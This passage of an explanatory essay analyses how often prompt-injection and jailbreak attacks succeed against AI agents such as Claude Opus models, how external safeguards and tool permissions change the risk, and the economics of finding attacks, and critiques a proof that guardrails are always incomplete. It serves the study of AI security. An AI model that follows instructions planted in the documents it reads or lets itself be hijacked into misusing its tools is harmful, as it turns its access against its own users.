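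Repeated attempts help the attacker a lot, but less than they would if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 8% of attempts succeed in 60% of scenarios and none ever succeed in the other 40%. The success rate would be 4.8% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 60% after a hundred, which is close to what testers measured for Opus 4.5. A deployer whose agent resembled the easy scenarios would face a much greater risk than the average suggests, while one whose agent resembled the hard ones would face very little. For example, VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attacks on the version that operated a screen mostly succeeded eventually.

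Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.5 failed against 0.5% of attempts in the public competition and 4.7% of the strong attacks. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where the rate for Opus 4.6 had been zero. This doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, because the attacker and the environment may have been different.

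Safeguards outside the model also account for some of the improvement. In tests of a browser agent, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. The older model with safeguards was safer than the newer one without them, which supports Raff and colleagues' advice to secure the whole system. But even with safeguards, the attack success rate on the screen-operating test of Opus 4.6 was 57.1% after 200 attempts, down from 78.6% without them.

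### Severity and effort

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, however much harm it does. In Cisco's tests, swearing and helping to plan a murder each counted as one failure. In the competition, hiding an email about a deadline counted as much as planting a security hole in a company's software. Most deployers should prefer a model that produces only profanity in 10% of attacks to one that produces working malware in 2%.

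The damage a hijacked agent can do depends mostly on what its tools allow. One that can only draft emails wastes its user's time, while one that can make payments may empty an account. In the break-even comparison between robust and ordinary models, each new permission raises r, the harm from a successful attack relative to that from an ordinary error. The deployer can lower r by withdrawing permissions, without making the model any more robust. People want browser agents because they can do many things, from filling in forms to downloading files, but Anthropic notes that this is also part of why they are hard to protect.

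The number of users matters as well. Suppose an agent reads 200 outside documents a day for each user, 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, and 2% of attacks succeed. A single user would suffer a successful attack about once in 250 days. With 100,000 users, there would be about 400 successful attacks a day.

Published rates are also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. An attempt may be an automated message that costs a fraction of a cent or an afternoon of an expert's work. The competition's prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack. This is not a market price, because many participants presumably worked for practice or status too, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Still, it suggests that attacks on leading agents were not yet expensive to find in early 2026.

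### A proof that guardrails are incomplete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, tries to show that some hostile prompts will always evade an AI system's guardrails, however much effort goes into them. He adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He reasons that guardrails are also a finite set of rules, so they too must leave gaps.

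His proof uses a hypothetical checker, a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof of that statement.

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that prints x is longer than n bits.
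3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program hardly grows with n, because writing n down takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long.
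5. The program is thus far shorter than n bits, yet it prints x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case and points out that nobody could test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces.

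The theorem is more secure than its application to jailbreaks. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs that print x, but a guardrail has to decide whether to block x, which it can do without proving anything about x. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be finite and would stop every jailbreak, but it would make the product useless. So NIST's summary, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, can be true only of systems that still answer legitimate requests, and the proof doesn't include that condition. The conclusion may well be right, because language is ambiguous and every model in the Cisco tests and the competition failed at least sometimes, but those results are better evidence for it than the proof is.

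Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that successful attacks exist, not how to find them or how rare they are. A model that fails on one prompt in ten and a model that fails on one in a trillion are both imperfect in Vassilev's sense, but only the second would deter most criminals. Vassilev accepts this and recommends that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one gets through. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

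Whether a company can reach that point depends partly on how often an attacker can reuse a discovery. As with the phisher's altered logos, finding a working attack costs c/p on average, where c is the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. If each use then earns the attacker v, the search pays when the number of uses exceeds

c / (pv).

Suppose an attempt costs $1, one in 2,000 succeeds, and each use of a successful attack earns $50. Finding an attack costs $2,000 on average, so the attacker has to use it more than 40 times to make a profit. A company that notices the attack and blocks it after ten uses makes the search unprofitable, even though one in 2,000 attempts still succeeds. But Vassilev warns that once a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers usually soon exploit it in others that share it. If ten companies run agents on the same model and each blocks the attack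 after ten uses, the attacker gets 100 uses and makes $3,000 in profit.
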